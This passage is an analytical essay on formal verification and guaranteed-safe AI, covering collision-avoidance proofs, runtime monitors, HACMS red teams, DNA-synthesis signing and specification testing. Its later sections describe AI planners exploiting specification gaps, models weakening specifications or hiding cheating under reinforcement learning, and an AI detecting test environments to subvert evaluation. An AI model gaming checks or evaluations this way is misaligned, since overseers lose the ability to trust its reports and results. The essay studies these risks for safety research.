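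With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, and a 95 per cent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. So the theorem gives a guarantee only at the cautious end of α's range, even though the true theory was certainly in the set and the computer could examine every alternative. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They also don't yet know how to calculate the posteriors efficiently for realistic theories, or how to correct for a neural network's errors in estimating them.

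### Pilots and the limits of free choice

Aircraft collision avoidance offers a test of conservative modelling on an industrial system. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing in the 2010s, advises a pilot to climb, descend or hold back when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up its advice in a large table of scores, which a computer produced by optimising against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The main aim was to avoid near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, but the optimisation also aimed to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily.

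In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out, for each kind of advice, the positions of the other aircraft for which a pilot who followed the advice would avoid a near-collision. They proved these safe regions correct with a theorem prover and then checked the table against them by computer, rather than trying to prove that the table was safe.

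The proof leaves the pilot considerable freedom. She may take up to five seconds to respond, and in the meantime may accelerate upwards or downwards at up to a third of gravity. After that she must move towards the advised vertical speed with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. If advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, she may climb faster. When new advice strengthens an earlier instruction, the model assumes that she responds within three seconds and accelerates at a third of gravity or more. But the proof also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, and that the sensors make no errors.

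The researchers checked about 649 billion points in the table, allowing the pilot a three-second delay. At about 15.2 billion of them, or 2.3 per cent, the table's advice was outside the safe region although different advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7 per cent include points from which no advice could prevent a near-collision.

A separate check, which assumed that the pilot responds at once, gave a similar figure of 2.4 per cent. In one of its counterexamples, the pilot's aircraft was climbing and the other was descending from 1,200 feet above. They would have passed safely, but the table advised the pilot not to climb, so she levelled off in the other aircraft's path and the two nearly collided about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began to improve them. The safe regions could expose such errors partly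 because they came from a different model from the one used to build the table.

Some of the 15.2 billion were false alarms, because the analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to later advice. In verification, a conservative model often produces a long list of alarms that somebody has to sort. An earlier check, described in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues), covered about 4.5 million head-on encounters and found 32,782 in which different advice would have been safe. The developers had already found some of the same problems through simulation.

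The proof assumes that pilots comply with the system's advice within five seconds, but in practice they may not. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the older collision-avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting orders. If a pilot obeys the controller instead of the system, the proof no longer applies. Allowing for this in the model wouldn't help, because if modeled pilots could ignore the advice, they could also fly into the other aircraft whatever it was, and no advice would count as safe. Airlines can make the assumption more reliable, without changing the model, by training pilots in which order to obey.

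### Monitors and fallbacks

If a model can't cover everything, engineers can try to detect when it has failed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a runtime monitor, which watches the AI in operation and disables it if the world model appears inaccurate. In some settings, disabling the AI would itself be dangerous. A car's controller can't safely be switched off on a motorway, for example, unless a trustworthy backup can bring the car to a safe state.

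Monitoring addresses the problem of unforeseen causes because a monitor can detect that an assumption is false without identifying why. If the model assumes that a car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the car manages only 1, the monitor can detect the shortfall whether the cause is ice, spilt oil or worn brakes.

But the warning has to arrive in time. A car that measures its grip only when it brakes will detect the ice when it is already too close to the car in front. Somebody has to design it to test its brakes gently beforehand or measure the temperature of the road. The backup also relies on a world model. That model's assumptions can be weaker, but on ice the backup still depends on the same tyres.

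Operators can also shorten the period a guarantee has to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With ε at one in a million, the bound for 10,000 steps is about 99 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a million. But a hundred periods of 10,000 steps add up to a million steps, so the bound across all of them is still 37 per cent. Verifying the same AI against the same model each time does not improve that bound unless people have learned something new about the world.

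The ACAS X researchers proposed a different kind of check during flight. The system would compare each piece of advice with the safe regions and replace any that was unsafe. This would catch an error in the table, but not a false assumption in the proof. To catch a false assumption, a monitor would have to detect that the other aircraft was turning or that the pilot had not responded.

A monitor can detect only what somebody has arranged to measure. In the attack on WPA2, a monitor on the handshake would have recorded the access point resending a message, which is routine on a radio link. To detect the attack, it would have had to count how often a device installed the same key, and anyone who had thought to count that could have fixed the protocol instead. For some harms, the first measurable sign also comes too late. Switching off a DNA synthesiser is easy, but it doesn't help if the first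 evidence of a dangerous sequence is a patient with symptoms, because the customer has already had the DNA for weeks.

The measurements can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories fit any amount of data equally well. If the recording fails, the data start to favour the second theory, and the system learns that unrecorded harm doesn't count. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very likely keep both theories until the first failure. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject an action that would tamper with them, but this doesn't help if the recording fails by accident.

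## Are narrow safety properties easier to get right?

A guarantee against harm in general needs a very broad world model because harm can happen in so many ways. Supporters of GS AI can reply that developers should start with narrower requirements, such as proving that a drone never leaves a marked area or that a program never writes outside its own memory. Engineers have proved that real aircraft software meets requirements like these, which are plainly easier to write down than "do no harm". But a narrow requirement can still be wrong, and a machine can meet every requirement on a list and still hurt people.

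### Safety and liveness

The standard definitions come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If a run σ breaks a safety property P, there is a point i at which the damage is beyond repair:

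if σ ∉ P, then for some i, no continuation β gives σᵢβ ∈ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. It can always still happen, whatever the program has done so far:

for every finite sequence α, some continuation β gives αβ ∈ P

Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates safety and liveness properties with traffic lights. The safety property is that the lights for two crossing roads are never green together, and the liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green. A driver stuck at a red light can never be sure that the liveness property has failed, because the light might still change. If engineers instead require the light to turn green within two minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, and a runtime monitor can detect a violation when the two minutes are up.

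The two kinds also need different proofs. For a safety property, engineers look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. In the traffic light example, "at least one road has a red light" is an invariant if the controller always turns one light red before it turns the other green. Engineers can check each kind of step separately, no matter how long the system runs. For a liveness property, they need a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the seconds left on a timer.

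Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For the sorting routine, the safety part is that if the routine stops, its output is an ordered rearrangement of the input, and the liveness part is that it stops. A routine that loops forever satisfies the safety part, and traffic lights stuck on red in every direction satisfy the rule against two greens. A system can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, which is safe for a DNA synthesiser but not for an aircraft in flight.

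### What the strict definition leaves out

Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour, such as that an AI is truthful or can explain its actions, rather than in this strict sense. A defence of GS AI based on narrow safety properties therefore covers only part of their proposal. It doesn't cover their bounds on probability either, because no single run shows whether the chance of harm is below one in a million.

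Secrecy isn't a safety property either, because it depends on how a program's runs compare with each other, as with the program that leaked one bit of a password. A program that outputs the result of a coin toss reveals nothing about a secret bit, but its possible runs include every combination of secret and output. Any set of allowed runs that includes all of these also includes every run of a program that outputs the secret itself.

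Engineers can partly get around this by reasoning about two copies of a program that have different secrets but otherwise identical inputs. The requirement that the two copies never produce different outputs is a safety property of the pair. But the proof has to cover two runs at once, and it applies only to outputs included in the model, which is why the seL4 proof didn't rule out timing leaks.

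A property can also be a strict safety property without being narrow. "The AI never injures anyone" has the right form, since every injury happens at some moment. The difficulty is that "injures" refers to events all over the world. The properties engineers have found easy to prove are about the machine's own memory, messages or position.

### Run-time errors in Airbus software

One of the narrowest properties of a program is that it never makes a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list or computing a number too large for its storage. The last kind of error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket. In 2003 Astrée, a tool built by Patrick Cousot's group in Paris, automatically proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, more than 100,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors.

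Astrée analyses a program without running it. In the simplest form of the method, the tool calculates a range for each variable that is sure to contain every value the variable can take. If x lies between 1 and 100, dividing by x is safe. The range may also include values the variable never takes, which can cause false alarms. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and the program computes y = x − x. A tool that uses only the range of x calculates that y lies between −10 and 10, so it warns about a division by y + 5, although y + 5 is always 5. Astrée avoids most such alarms by also tracking how variables relate to each other.

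The analysis needs almost no specification, because the rules of the C language mostly define what counts as a run-time error. That removes most of the risk of proving the wrong property. But the tool relies on an assumed range for each sensor reading, and software free of run-time errors could still fly an aircraft into the ground.

Narrow properties also take much less work to prove. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the proof of seL4's full specification took 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. Facebook's analysis tool Infer, which looked for only two kinds of error, could check all the code of the company's phone apps in four hours.

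### Red teams against the HACMS aircraft

The best test of narrow properties under attack is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles, and a red team of professional hackers tried to break in before and after the rebuild. The aircraft among them were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

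At the start, the red team had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that Little Bird was immune to such attacks, but the red team reached its flight-control computer too.

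The researchers then proved a few properties of the rebuilt quadcopter's software. It never misuses memory, and it drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. It also has a liveness property, which is that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the aircraft. An attacker can still jam the radio so that no message arrives. The red team had six weeks with the source code again and failed to get in.

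For the second round, the engineers put seL4 on the communications computer and split its software into two partitions. One held the verified code for communicating with the ground, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera program. This time the red team started with full administrator rights over the Linux partition. Fisher and colleagues report that after another six weeks, the team had neither broken out of the partition nor disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test, the attackers destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was in the air, and the quadcopter kept flying normally.

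This second result is the stronger evidence. The first quadcopter had essentially no security, so requiring credentials would have stopped many attacks even without a proof. The partition test targeted one proved property, that code in one partition cannot interfere with the other, and gave skilled attackers every advantage except physical access. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the project page of the group behind seL4, reports that in 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme, judged ten years on.

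The red team's account of the final vehicles is more mixed. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits them with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but also lists remaining weaknesses. An aircraft could break its geofence, the software limit that should keep it inside a set area. The team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had poorly modeled how fast it could slow down. Draper attributes both problems to specifications that did not match what people wanted. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the red team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any later test, but the red team's report contradicts this and is better evidence on this point.

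Even for a requirement as narrow as "stay inside this area", a specification can look right and still fail. Suppose a geofence specification requires a drone to brake when it reaches the boundary. If the drone is flying at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it will stop 40 metres outside, even though the software did exactly what the specification required. Braking earlier fixes this, but the property then depends on the drone's braking rate, the wind and the accuracy of its position. The HACMS ground vehicle failed because of a figure of this kind.

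Draper Laboratory also reports that non-expert users could misjudge what each tool had verified and so overestimate their security. This is a particular danger with narrow properties, because "verified" sounds much broader than "never misuses memory".

### DNA synthesis in two versions

Proposals for DNA synthesisers show how much depends on the choice of property. Tegmark and Omohundro originally proposed that a synthesiser would operate only with a proof that its product was safe for people. Expressed as a safety property, this requirement is that the machine never makes a harmful sequence.

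Nobody can check this property today. A sequence might be the genome of a new virus, or do harm only when somebody inserts it into a human cell, so the proof would need a theory that predicts the effects of any sequence on the body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The figure is rhetorical, but biologists do lack such a theory, and he adds that they don't yet know what all the DNA in people does. Although the harm would happen at a definite moment, that could be months after the DNA had left the machine.

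Omohundro has since described a more modest version. He accepts that AI cannot yet tell whether a sequence is harmful, and suggests that a synthesiser should make a sequence only if a governing body has signed it. The signature might come from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that reviews new research. The property becomes:

the machine never starts a sequence without the authority's valid signature on exactly that sequence

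A computer can check this before every job, and a violation would be detectable inside the machine at once. The proof covers a small program and involves no biology. But it depends on tamper-detecting hardware, a well-guarded signing key and the assumption that nobody can forge a signature, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

The signing authority now has to make all the biological judgements. Suppose it approves only one harmful sequence in every 100,000 requests. After a million requests it will have signed ten harmful sequences, and the synthesisers will make all ten without violating their specification.

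Moving the judgement to the signer still has advantages. Today anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy a synthesiser that doesn't check what it makes. Under the signature rule, thousands of machines and customers would depend on one body that people can inspect. That body could refuse known dangerous sequences, such as smallpox, from the first day. It could also refuse anything it didn't understand, though this would hinder some research. But the proof wouldn't bound the probability of harm. Getting such a bound, which the definition of GS AI requires, would mean estimating how often the signer makes mistakes.

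### Harm through permitted actions

A signed but dangerous sequence does harm without breaking any rule, and software can do the same. A supporter of proof-carrying code raised this problem in an online discussion of GS AI. He thinks programmers can prove that a program never overruns its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With more work, he thinks, they could prove that it always behaves as specified, even under attack. But he asks how anyone could prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server.

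Each request is allowed on its own, and the series is harmful only because of a bug in a server that the program's developers have never seen. The developers could forbid the program to send anything at all, but that would make it useless for most purposes. Forbidding only the series that triggers the bug would require somebody to have found the bug first. The commenter adds that showing a piece of DNA to be harmless is the same problem in a much murkier setting, since every part of the server example is software that a computer could simulate exactly.

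Omohundro proposes protecting the server instead. He wants AI systems to help rebuild the world's software and hardware so that attackers provably cannot break them, whatever requests they send. HACMS is good evidence for this approach on a small scale. The researchers proved that no code running in the other partition could reach the flight controls, without proving anything about the camera software or the red team's code.

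Narrow properties therefore seem much more useful for protecting a known component than for showing that a component is harmless to everything else. But somebody has to rebuild each component worth protecting, and most servers will stay unverified for years.

### Leveson's case for whole systems

Even when engineers have designed every part of a system and each part meets its requirements, an accident can happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any single component. A reliable valve, for example, may be safe or unsafe depending on what it is connected to and who operates it.

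One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect contact with the ground, but the jolt of the legs unfolding during descent could produce a brief false signal. Engineers knew about this and regarded it as normal. The software was written to treat such a signal as a landing, so, according to the investigators' most likely explanation, it shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. In Leveson's reading, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had allowed for how they would interact. A valid proof that the engines always stop after a landing signal would not have prevented the crash.

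The engineers proved the wrong property, and "the engines never stop above the ground" would have saved the lander. This supports Leveson, because that is a property of the legs, software and engines together. Her own method starts from the losses people want to avoid, works out which states of the whole system could lead to them, and then derives a limit for each part. Those limits may be narrow enough to prove. So her argument counts against lists of properties chosen because they are easy to verify, and much less against lists derived from the dangers. She also includes operators, managers and regulators in the system, and nobody can prove how they will behave.

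### From a list of properties to a claim of safety

Combining the proofs is the easy part. Alpern and Schneider point out that several safety properties together form another safety property, so a machine that provably satisfies each item on a list satisfies the whole list. To get from there to a claim about harm, one can split the risk in two:

P(harm) ≤ P(some property on the list fails) + P(harm although every property holds)

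Proofs reduce the first term to the extent that their assumptions are true. The second term includes the signer's ten mistakes, the unknown bug in the server and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, and further proofs of the same properties don't change it.

To bound the second term, developers need an argument that every serious route to harm violates at least one listed property. They have to start from the harms, as Leveson does, and name the routes they have left out. For the HACMS aircraft, the routes were mostly ways for a remote attacker to take control, which security researchers had studied for decades. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose assistant, so proving a set of properties would provide little evidence of its overall safety.

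The properties also have to be compatible. Suppose a drone must never leave its area and must never come within 50 metres of another aircraft. If it is hovering just inside the boundary when another aircraft flies towards it from the middle of the area, it may have to break one rule to obey the other. The designers can rank the rules, or prove that the drone never reaches a position where every available action breaks a rule. They also need some liveness properties, since a drone that never takes off would satisfy every safety property.

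If a property depends on someone else's judgement, the safety claim has to include evidence about that person or body. The signature rule needs a record of the authority's errors, and a geofence needs someone to check that the map is right. Finally, the testers should try to cause the harm by any means, including ones that break no rule. The HACMS red team found the geofence and braking problems, which the specification writers had missed, by attacking whole vehicles.

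## What changes when the system being checked searches for gaps?

The HACMS red team found the weak geofence because it was trying to make the vehicles fail. The vehicles' own software did not look for gaps in its specification. It ran the same instructions whether or not a gap existed, so it would reach one only if the wind, a pilot or an attacker caused it to. seL4 and CompCert don't look for gaps either. But many AI systems compare possible actions and choose the one that scores best, so they may choose an action that exploits a gap because it scores well.

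Suppose a drone must not fly over a school, and under its specification this is checked by recording the drone's position once a second. At 20 metres per second, the drone can cut across a corner of the forbidden area between two recordings, as long as it spends less than 20 metres inside. A drone on a fixed route would do this only by coincidence, but a planner that looks for the quickest route will do it often, because the shortcut saves time and the specification doesn't count it as a violation.

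The planner can choose a route over the school without having that as a goal. Precautions usually take time, money or energy, so a plan that omits them tends to score higher. How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, the degree to which a system searches many options for the one that scores best under a given measure.

### Could a bridge obey every rule and still fall?

Omohundro defended GS AI in an online discussion by pointing to bridges. Critics had predicted that proofs about the physical world would cover only rough approximations over short periods. He replied that the world has about five million bridges, that many have stood for hundreds of years, and that failures are rare enough to make the news. Engineers achieve this with precise design rules, equations and tables of material properties, and they know the conditions in which these apply. He argued that an AI that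 designs bridges should follow the same rules, which engineers could write in Lean, a proof assistant. The claim that a design follows the rules would then be a theorem, and anyone could check its proof without trusting the designer.

A commenter answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone in charge of a bridge who wanted it to collapse could follow modern design principles and still bring it down by searching for unsafe designs that the rules allow. The commenter also doubted that the rules are precise enough to prove that a design follows them.

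Omohundro accepted part of this. He had used the bridges only to answer the claim about rough approximations. He still saw advantages in a formal version, because people could be sure that a design followed the rules without relying on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. But he agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. Against those, he wants proofs that cover every action that a specified class of adversaries could take.

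The commenter's point seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it doesn't need a malicious designer.

Bridges have a good safety record, but that record covers only the designs that well-meaning engineers chose, which are a small part of what the rules allow. A proof of compliance shows only that the rules allow a design. Suppose the rules limit the load on each beam but not how far the deck may sway in the wind. An AI that looks for the cheapest permitted design will tend towards light, flexible decks, which wind can shake apart. A human engineer might reject such a deck on sight, for reasons the rules don't include.

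Gaps also cause accidents when nobody looks for them, but that can take much longer. Omohundro's example is the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a container ship lost power and struck a pier, killing six people. He thinks the designers could have foreseen such a collision. The bridge had stood with that weakness since 1977, and someone who wanted it to fall and could cut a ship's power could have exploited the weakness much sooner.

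### One plan in 100,000

A simple calculation shows how search changes the risk. Suppose that of all the plans a verifier would accept, one in 100,000 exploits a gap and does harm. A system that picks an acceptable plan at random does harm with probability 0.001 per cent. If it generates a million acceptable plans, about ten of them will be harmful, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

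If harmful plans always score higher than harmless ones, the system will almost certainly choose a harmful plan.

The calculation assumes that the plans are independent draws from the same source and the system picks the one with the highest score. The assumption about how harmful plans score matters most. If they score no better than others, searching makes no difference. The table adds two cases in between. In both, scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and harmful plans score one or three standard deviations higher on average.

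| Advantage of harmful plans | Chance that the best of a million plans is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001% |
| One standard deviation | about 0.08% |
| Three standard deviations | about 29% |
| Every harmful plan beats every harmless one | 99.995% |

With the smaller advantage, harm is about 80 times as likely as under a random choice but still rare. A billion candidates would raise the probability of harm to about 0.3 per cent. Nobody knows how large the advantage is for real systems, so the figures show only that a rare gap can become a likely failure.

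A planner can also find gaps faster than random sampling would. If a computer takes 10,000 photographs and keeps the one that a face detector scores highest, it will probably keep a picture of a face. If it repeatedly adjusts the pixels of one picture to raise the score, it may produce a pattern that no person would recognize as a face.

Some alignment researchers blame the system's design rather than the specification. They object to building a system that searches for whatever plan a grader scores highest, and argue that one that considers only a few ordinary plans would be much less likely to find a plan that exploits the grader's errors. This is true when the system chooses a plan, but training is also a search, because developers repeatedly adjust the model to raise its score. The model may therefore have learned to exploit a gap during training, even if it later proposes only one plan.

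An error rate measured on ordinary behaviour, such as the ε in the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, does not apply to plans that a search has selected. But if the proof's assumptions are true and every acceptable plan is harmless, a planner can examine any number of plans without adding risk.

### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that optimisation can make a specification fail. When "harm" is too hard to define, engineers can use a proxy that is easier to measure and usually correlates with harm. A proxy that is reliable in normal situations may stop correlating with harm once a system optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. A system that plans well may therefore need a highly accurate specification.

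Their remedy, given in a footnote, is a specification that a system can satisfy completely, "to relieve optimisation pressure". A system that must minimise pollution always has a reason to keep searching, but one that must only keep pollution below a fixed limit can stop at the first plan that does so, because all such plans are equally good. In the example with a million plans, the chance of harm would fall back to one in 100,000.

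The limit must be one that real plans can reach. A probability can never exceed 1, but a system told to maximize the probability of success can always try to raise it from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

A larger difficulty is that safety is rarely a system's only goal. A delivery company wants its drones to avoid the school and to arrive as fast as possible. The planner therefore searches for the fastest route that satisfies the safety specification, and that search finds the unrecorded corner. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages a data centre and is trained for "optimal allocation" within economic, legal and security constraints. Even if the system fully satisfies those constraints, the pressure on them continues, because the best allocation may be one that only just meets them. To remove the pressure, designers would have to cap the task too, for instance by asking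 for delivery within 30 minutes, but competitors who set no cap might then have faster drones.

The remedy also depends on how hard the specification is to satisfy, because a system that stops at the first acceptable plan still has to find one. Let g be the share of candidate plans that satisfy the specification in the intended way, and h the share that satisfy it only through a gap. The first acceptable plan exploits a gap with probability

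h / (g + h)

If g is one in ten and h is one in a million, this is about 0.001 per cent. If the task is so hard that g is one in a billion, with h unchanged, it is about 99.9 per cent. A fully satisfiable specification therefore protects people best on tasks with many good solutions, and much less on the very hard problems where they most want an AI's help.

### Verified code that fails its tests

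Programs written by language models show how poorly a formal check can serve its purpose. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, a verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. The reproduction used Claude Opus 4.7. For three sets of programming problems, the researchers checked whether any of the programs' postconditions, which state what must be true of a result, used a definition from the specification.

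| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that uses the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so their proofs established, for example, that the program would stop, but not that it would give the right answer. Vempaty and colleagues trace this to the prompt, which contained an example without a postcondition and a list of expected results that Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. The last row understates the number of meaningful proofs, since a program can state a useful postcondition in its own terms.

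In a second experiment, the researchers used their own system to write Rust programs and required every verified component to have a postcondition that used the specification. Even so, 11.48 per cent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.82 per cent on another. One possible cause is a specification that is too weak. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 can be verified. But a faulty test or a translation error could also make a verified program fail, so these percentages don't directly measure how often the specifications were bad.

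Neither experiment shows a model looking for gaps. Researchers could measure the effect of search by giving a model more attempts at each problem and seeing whether a larger share of its verified programs failed the tests.

A system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts something will probably favour programs that are easy to prove, including useless ones. A program that exploits a weak specification, such as a sorting routine that returns nothing, often has an easy proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a correct program with a correct specification can still fail verification if the verifier lacks intermediate facts it needs.

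Reinforcement learning adds to the pressure to find gaps, because developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its work. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that if the model also writes the specification, a proof certifies whatever the model wrote, and it cites studies that found weakened specifications in practice. It proposes fixing the specification in advance and letting an audit of the submitted work overrule the verifier. The audit ignores the model's written reasoning, because penalising reasoning that reveals cheating trains models to hide it. Fixing the specification prevents the model from weakening it, but any gap already in it remains throughout training.

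### Attackers already search for gaps

Security engineers have always had to assume that attackers are looking for gaps. They read source code, try unusual inputs and exploit whatever a proof left out, such as the repeated key installation in WPA2. For verified security software, an AI that searches for gaps is therefore a stronger version of a familiar threat. Omohundro notes that sophisticated attacks still require rare skills, and he expects AI to make them far more common.

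Verification can work against an opponent who searches for gaps if the proof covers everything the opponent can do. Omohundro mentions branch and bound, in which a computer divides the possible actions into regions, discards each region it can prove safe, and divides the rest further. The HACMS red team failed to break out of its partition, which is evidence that proofs can work against such an opponent.

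The red team could reach the flight controls only through a narrow interface, which engineers could describe completely. A planner that buys goods or advises people acts through many channels, and closing them would make it useless. The planner may also search the same world model that the verifier uses. If that model predicts better outcomes than a plan would produce, the error can both raise the plan's score and lead the verifier to approve it. A separate model for the verifier should help, as it did in the ACAS X study, unless both models contain the same error.

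### Repair after failure

Conventional specifications improve because people learn from failures. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The formal models of WPA2 also improved after the attack. Omohundro thinks formal methods are more common in hardware than in software because programmers can usually fix errors after release, while errors in a finished chip are much more expensive to fix.

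People can learn in this way only if they survive the failure, notice it and find its cause. If a DNA synthesiser made a pathogen that killed millions, biologists might find the gap in the synthesiser's specification and close it, but the victims would already be dead. The first specification therefore has to be good enough to prevent harm of this kind.

Search also makes repairs less effective. Suppose that ten of a million possible plans each exploit a different gap, and that all ten score higher than any harmless plan. If the system chose plans at random, closing each gap would remove a tenth of the original risk. A planner that chooses the highest-scoring plan will instead keep failing until engineers have closed all ten gaps. If several gaps share a cause, engineers can close them together by fixing it.

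Developers can try to provoke failures in tests, where the damage should be small. But this requires the tests to be isolated, and in 2026 several tests of AI systems turned out to be less isolated than assumed. The system must also behave in the test as it would in use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI might detect features unique to the test environment and use them to subvert the evaluation. If a failure would be irreversible, developers therefore need to limit the planner's options, or how widely it searches, before they first use it.

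## How can a specification be checked, and can AI help write it?

When a first failure would be irreversible, people have to find the gaps in a specification before they rely on it. Nobody can prove that a specification expresses what people want, but engineers have several ways to show when it doesn't. AI systems now write both proofs and specifications. A small program can check the proofs, but the specifications need as much validation as those written by people.

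### Five ways to test a specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example that GPT-4 wrote in the verification language Dafny. The function should return the elements that two lists have in common, and the specification requires that

every element of the result is in both lists, and the result has no repeats

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it, just as such a function satisfies the first specification of sorting. A corrected specification would require that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

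An engineer can find such a mistake by trying to prove consequences she expects from the specification. If the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the result should contain 2. She will fail to derive this from GPT-4's specification, because it also allows the empty list. She can do this before anyone has written the program. But the method exposes an omission only if somebody thinks of a consequence of the missing requirement. If the researchers who modelled WPA2 had tried to prove that a device never installs the same key twice, they would have failed, but it didn't occur to anyone to try.

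A second check looks for properties that hold vacuously, meaning they are true only because the situation they describe never arises. Suppose engineers prove that a DNA synthesiser never starts a job without a valid signature, but a slip in their model means the modelled machine can never start a job at all. The proof would succeed even if the machine ignored signatures. To detect this, the engineers can try to prove that the modelled machine never starts a job. If they succeed, the first proof is no evidence that the machine checks signatures. Tools can run such checks automatically, but a property can pass them and still be too weak. GPT-4's specification, for example, isn't vacuous, because it forbids a result containing a number that is in neither list.

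If the specification is a program, engineers can run it and compare its outputs with the implementation's. Amazon's engineers do this for Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may access what. They wrote a model of Cedar in the proof assistant Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding access always overrides one that permits it. They then ran the model and the real implementation, written in Rust, on millions of random inputs to look for disagreements, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for Rust programs that an AI had written and a tool had translated into Lean. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 yielded a program that passed its tests, was successfully translated and gave the same outputs in both languages. The comparison can't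 reveal a mistake that both versions share. If Cedar's designers had misunderstood what companies want, the model and the implementation could both be wrong and still agree on every input.

Engineers can also alter the program on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds. If the common-elements function still passes verification when changed to return the empty list, the specification is missing something. The researchers who studied IronFleet did this by hand when they switched off its handling of repeated requests. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates the idea for Dafny. In the two case studies in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* (Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues, 2023), the specifications detected only 40 and 60 per cent of random changes to the models. Some undetected changes may be harmless, so a person has to check which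 ones matter.

Altering a program exposes a missing requirement only if the original program meets that requirement. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, so removing that code revealed the missing requirement. The same test would not have exposed WPA2's missing requirement against reinstalling keys, because its design already reinstalled them.

Independent review has no such limit, because a reviewer may think of a danger that no tool was built to detect. But reviewers are unreliable, as the "strong" label shows. Lahiri reports that, in the same evaluation, automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed. Reviewers may also overlook the same problems as the writer.

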